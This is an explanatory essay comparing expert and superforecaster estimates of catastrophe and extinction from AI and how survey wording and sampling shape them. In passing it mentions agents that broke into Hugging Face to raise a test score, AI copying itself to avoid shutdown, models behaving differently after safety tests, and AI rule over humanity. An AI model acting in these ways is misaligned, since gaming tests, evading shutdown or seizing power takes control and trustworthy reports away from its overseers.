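The 90% who didn't reply might have answered differently. In the 2023 round, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks its 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places it looked for names. All the answers came a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face.

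Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer, much smaller survey, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to cover the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. These answers can't be converted into a probability of extinction, because "very plausible" could mean 20% to one person and 80% to another.

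### Experts and superforecasters

Superforecasters have usually given much lower probabilities than people who specialise in AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces a tournament that brought the two groups together from June to October 2022. Participants worked in teams and could win money for accurate answers. The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' judgement would produce agreement, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that discussion changed almost nobody's mind.

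In one question, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a new panel a very similar question between 19 May and 10 June 2026. This time it asked people to assume either that AI in 2030 would still be only a capable assistant to human workers or that it would match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers for catastrophes caused by AI, using the 2026 figures in the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

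| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert who accepted the 2026 medians and gave slow and rapid progress a 50% chance each would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

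Superforecasters tend to doubt that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people, but they still expect it to do serious harm, and they think this is somewhat more likely than experts do. In 2026 the Institute also asked for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert said 62%, and the public said 35%.

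### Eight weeks of debate

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why the two camps disagreed. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* that the sceptics typically spent 80 hours on the project and the worried participants 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

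The project defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The definition excluded a future in which AIs or a dictator ruled forever but kept everyone comfortable.

Despite their different risk estimates, both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics thought killing everyone would stay difficult even for advanced AI. Compared with the worried group, they also thought AIs would less often develop goals that lead to extinction, and they had more faith in society's response.

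The sceptics gave a 30% chance of disaster over the next thousand years, and the worried group 40%, when disaster included outcomes such as a huge fall in population or wellbeing. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. They put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.12%, so they must expect most of the danger to come later or to be less severe than an existential catastrophe.

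Some of the disagreement came from different starting points. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to predict the future.

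One reader of the results thought the superforecasters' reaction was strong evidence against the worried group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had not persuaded people chosen for their good judgement. Another reader replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain more than someone who expects past patterns to continue. The worried group thought that survival "requires many things to go right", so in its view the optimists needed the long argument.

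Participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow a 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 points. The sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face was partly what they asked for, although the agents were trying to get a test score rather than lasting power.

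### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' main question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who gives 2% to extinction and 8% to permanent disempowerment without extinction should answer 10%. Reporting that answer as a 10% chance of extinction would exaggerate their estimate of extinction risk fivefold.

The median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5% whether or not the question was limited to the next 100 years, according to IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. A deadline should normally matter, so either the researchers expected nearly all the danger within a century, or many of them didn't think hard about the deadline.

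The researchers' forecasts about work give a reason to suspect that they answered carelessly. In the 2024 round, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be automated by 2098. A machine that did every task better should be able to do every job, so it is hard to see why the second date is 56 years later.

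The threshold for a catastrophe matters even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030. But losses of more than $100 billion, a level Hurricane Katrina exceeded, were enough to qualify as catastrophic.

Portfolio cites a study in which more than 4,000 AI researchers gave their main concern about AI in their own words, and only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict a median of 10%, since someone can give extinction a one in ten chance and still worry more about fake videos or unemployment.

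Even the organisers of a survey can misreport what it asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the panel the institute used in 2026, needed a correction after readers noticed that it had misdescribed one question. Panellists had predicted how the panel would later judge events, rather than giving their own probability.

Who is surveyed can matter more than all of this. People who chose to attend a Harvard talk on AI risk gave a median of 50% on a question adapted from AI Impacts. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk community gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who expect disaster are more likely to attend such a talk or work on existential risk, and hearing the arguments every day may then raise their estimates further.

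### What well-known people have said

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Hinton thought 10% was not unreasonable, but IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying "nobody knows how to estimate it".

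Some insiders give much higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no deadline, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Irving was speaking in an interview series by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts and admits they aren't representative. Researchers who think the danger is negligible have less reason to give an interview about it.

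Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* gives estimates as high as Yudkowsky's 95% to 100% and as low as the investor Marc Andreessen's 0%. In 2024 Barnett wrote that several people at MIRI seemed to put the chance of doom this century above 80% if there was no global pause, while his own figure was below 20%. Many people would consider even a 15% chance of extinction a good reason to stop, but Barnett was reluctant to stop because he also expected AI to be very good for people now alive.

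Williams and MIRI assume in their estimates that nobody slows AI down, but most people who give estimates don't say what they assume about this. A reader of Hanania's post suspected that some optimists give low numbers because they expect governments to step in. Suppose the risk is 20% without strict rules and 2% with them. A forecaster who is 90% sure the rules will come should then estimate the risk at 3.8%. If politicians dropped the rules because her estimate was low, the risk would rise to 20%.

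### What are these numbers worth?

People in AI often call their personal probability of catastrophe "p(doom)". Cosmos Institute contrasts it with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who in 1662 used parish death records to calculate that about 36 in every 100 children died before the age of six. Anybody could check his figure against the same records. We have no records of civilisations that built superintelligence, so there is no base rate for p(doom). We can't learn much from the outcome either, because a 30% forecast is compatible with no catastrophe, and the forecaster may not survive if one happens.

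The superforecasters' record doesn't solve this problem, because they earned it on questions that were settled fairly soon and often involved events with many precedents. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly points out that AI experts know a lot about the technology but have no track record of predicting when it will match people.

Cosmos Institute would prefer researchers to make narrower, testable claims, such as that models which pass safety tests will behave differently after release. It notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability for the next one. Making testable claims is good advice for researchers, but Cosmos Institute goes too far in concluding that estimates ranging from 0% to 99% are about as useful as no number at all. Anyone deciding how much to spend on a precaution is at least implicitly judging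 how likely the danger is.

Such a judgement needn't be precise. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction and is worth taking if that risk is above 1%. It is then worth taking whether the true figure is 2% or 17%, and AI Impacts' median and mean are both above the threshold. It would not be worth taking if the sceptics in the 2023 debates were right that the risk is 0.12%. Arguing over whether the risk is 10% or 18% is therefore mostly unhelpful, but it is worth trying to settle whether it is closer to one in a thousand or one in five.

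Collecting more opinions won't necessarily help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their typical answer matched the researchers' median, but the models learned from human writing, including a lot about p(doom), so their answers aren't 241 independent estimates.

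Forecasts of AI's abilities can be checked, and many have been too cautious. In 2016 AI Impacts' respondents gave machines an even chance of beating people at every task by 2061, and by 2024 they had moved the date to 2042. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its panel's forecasts fell far short of what the heads of AI companies were predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute has since acknowledged that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The pessimists' record isn't clearly better. One critic recalls that Yudkowsky expected a small group to write a self-improving program, and that he mocked the neural networks that later succeeded.

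Someone who underestimates how soon AI will solve hard mathematics problems may still be right about whether people will keep control of it. If you trust the experts on the 2026 panel about danger but think they are wrong to expect slow progress, their answers suggest moving from their 2% towards their 10%, a large change but still far below Yudkowsky's figure. That 10% could itself be far too high or too low, and we can't learn which from a benchmark. Most of the questions from the 2023 debates will have answers in 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how far we should trust the more accurate side about 2100.
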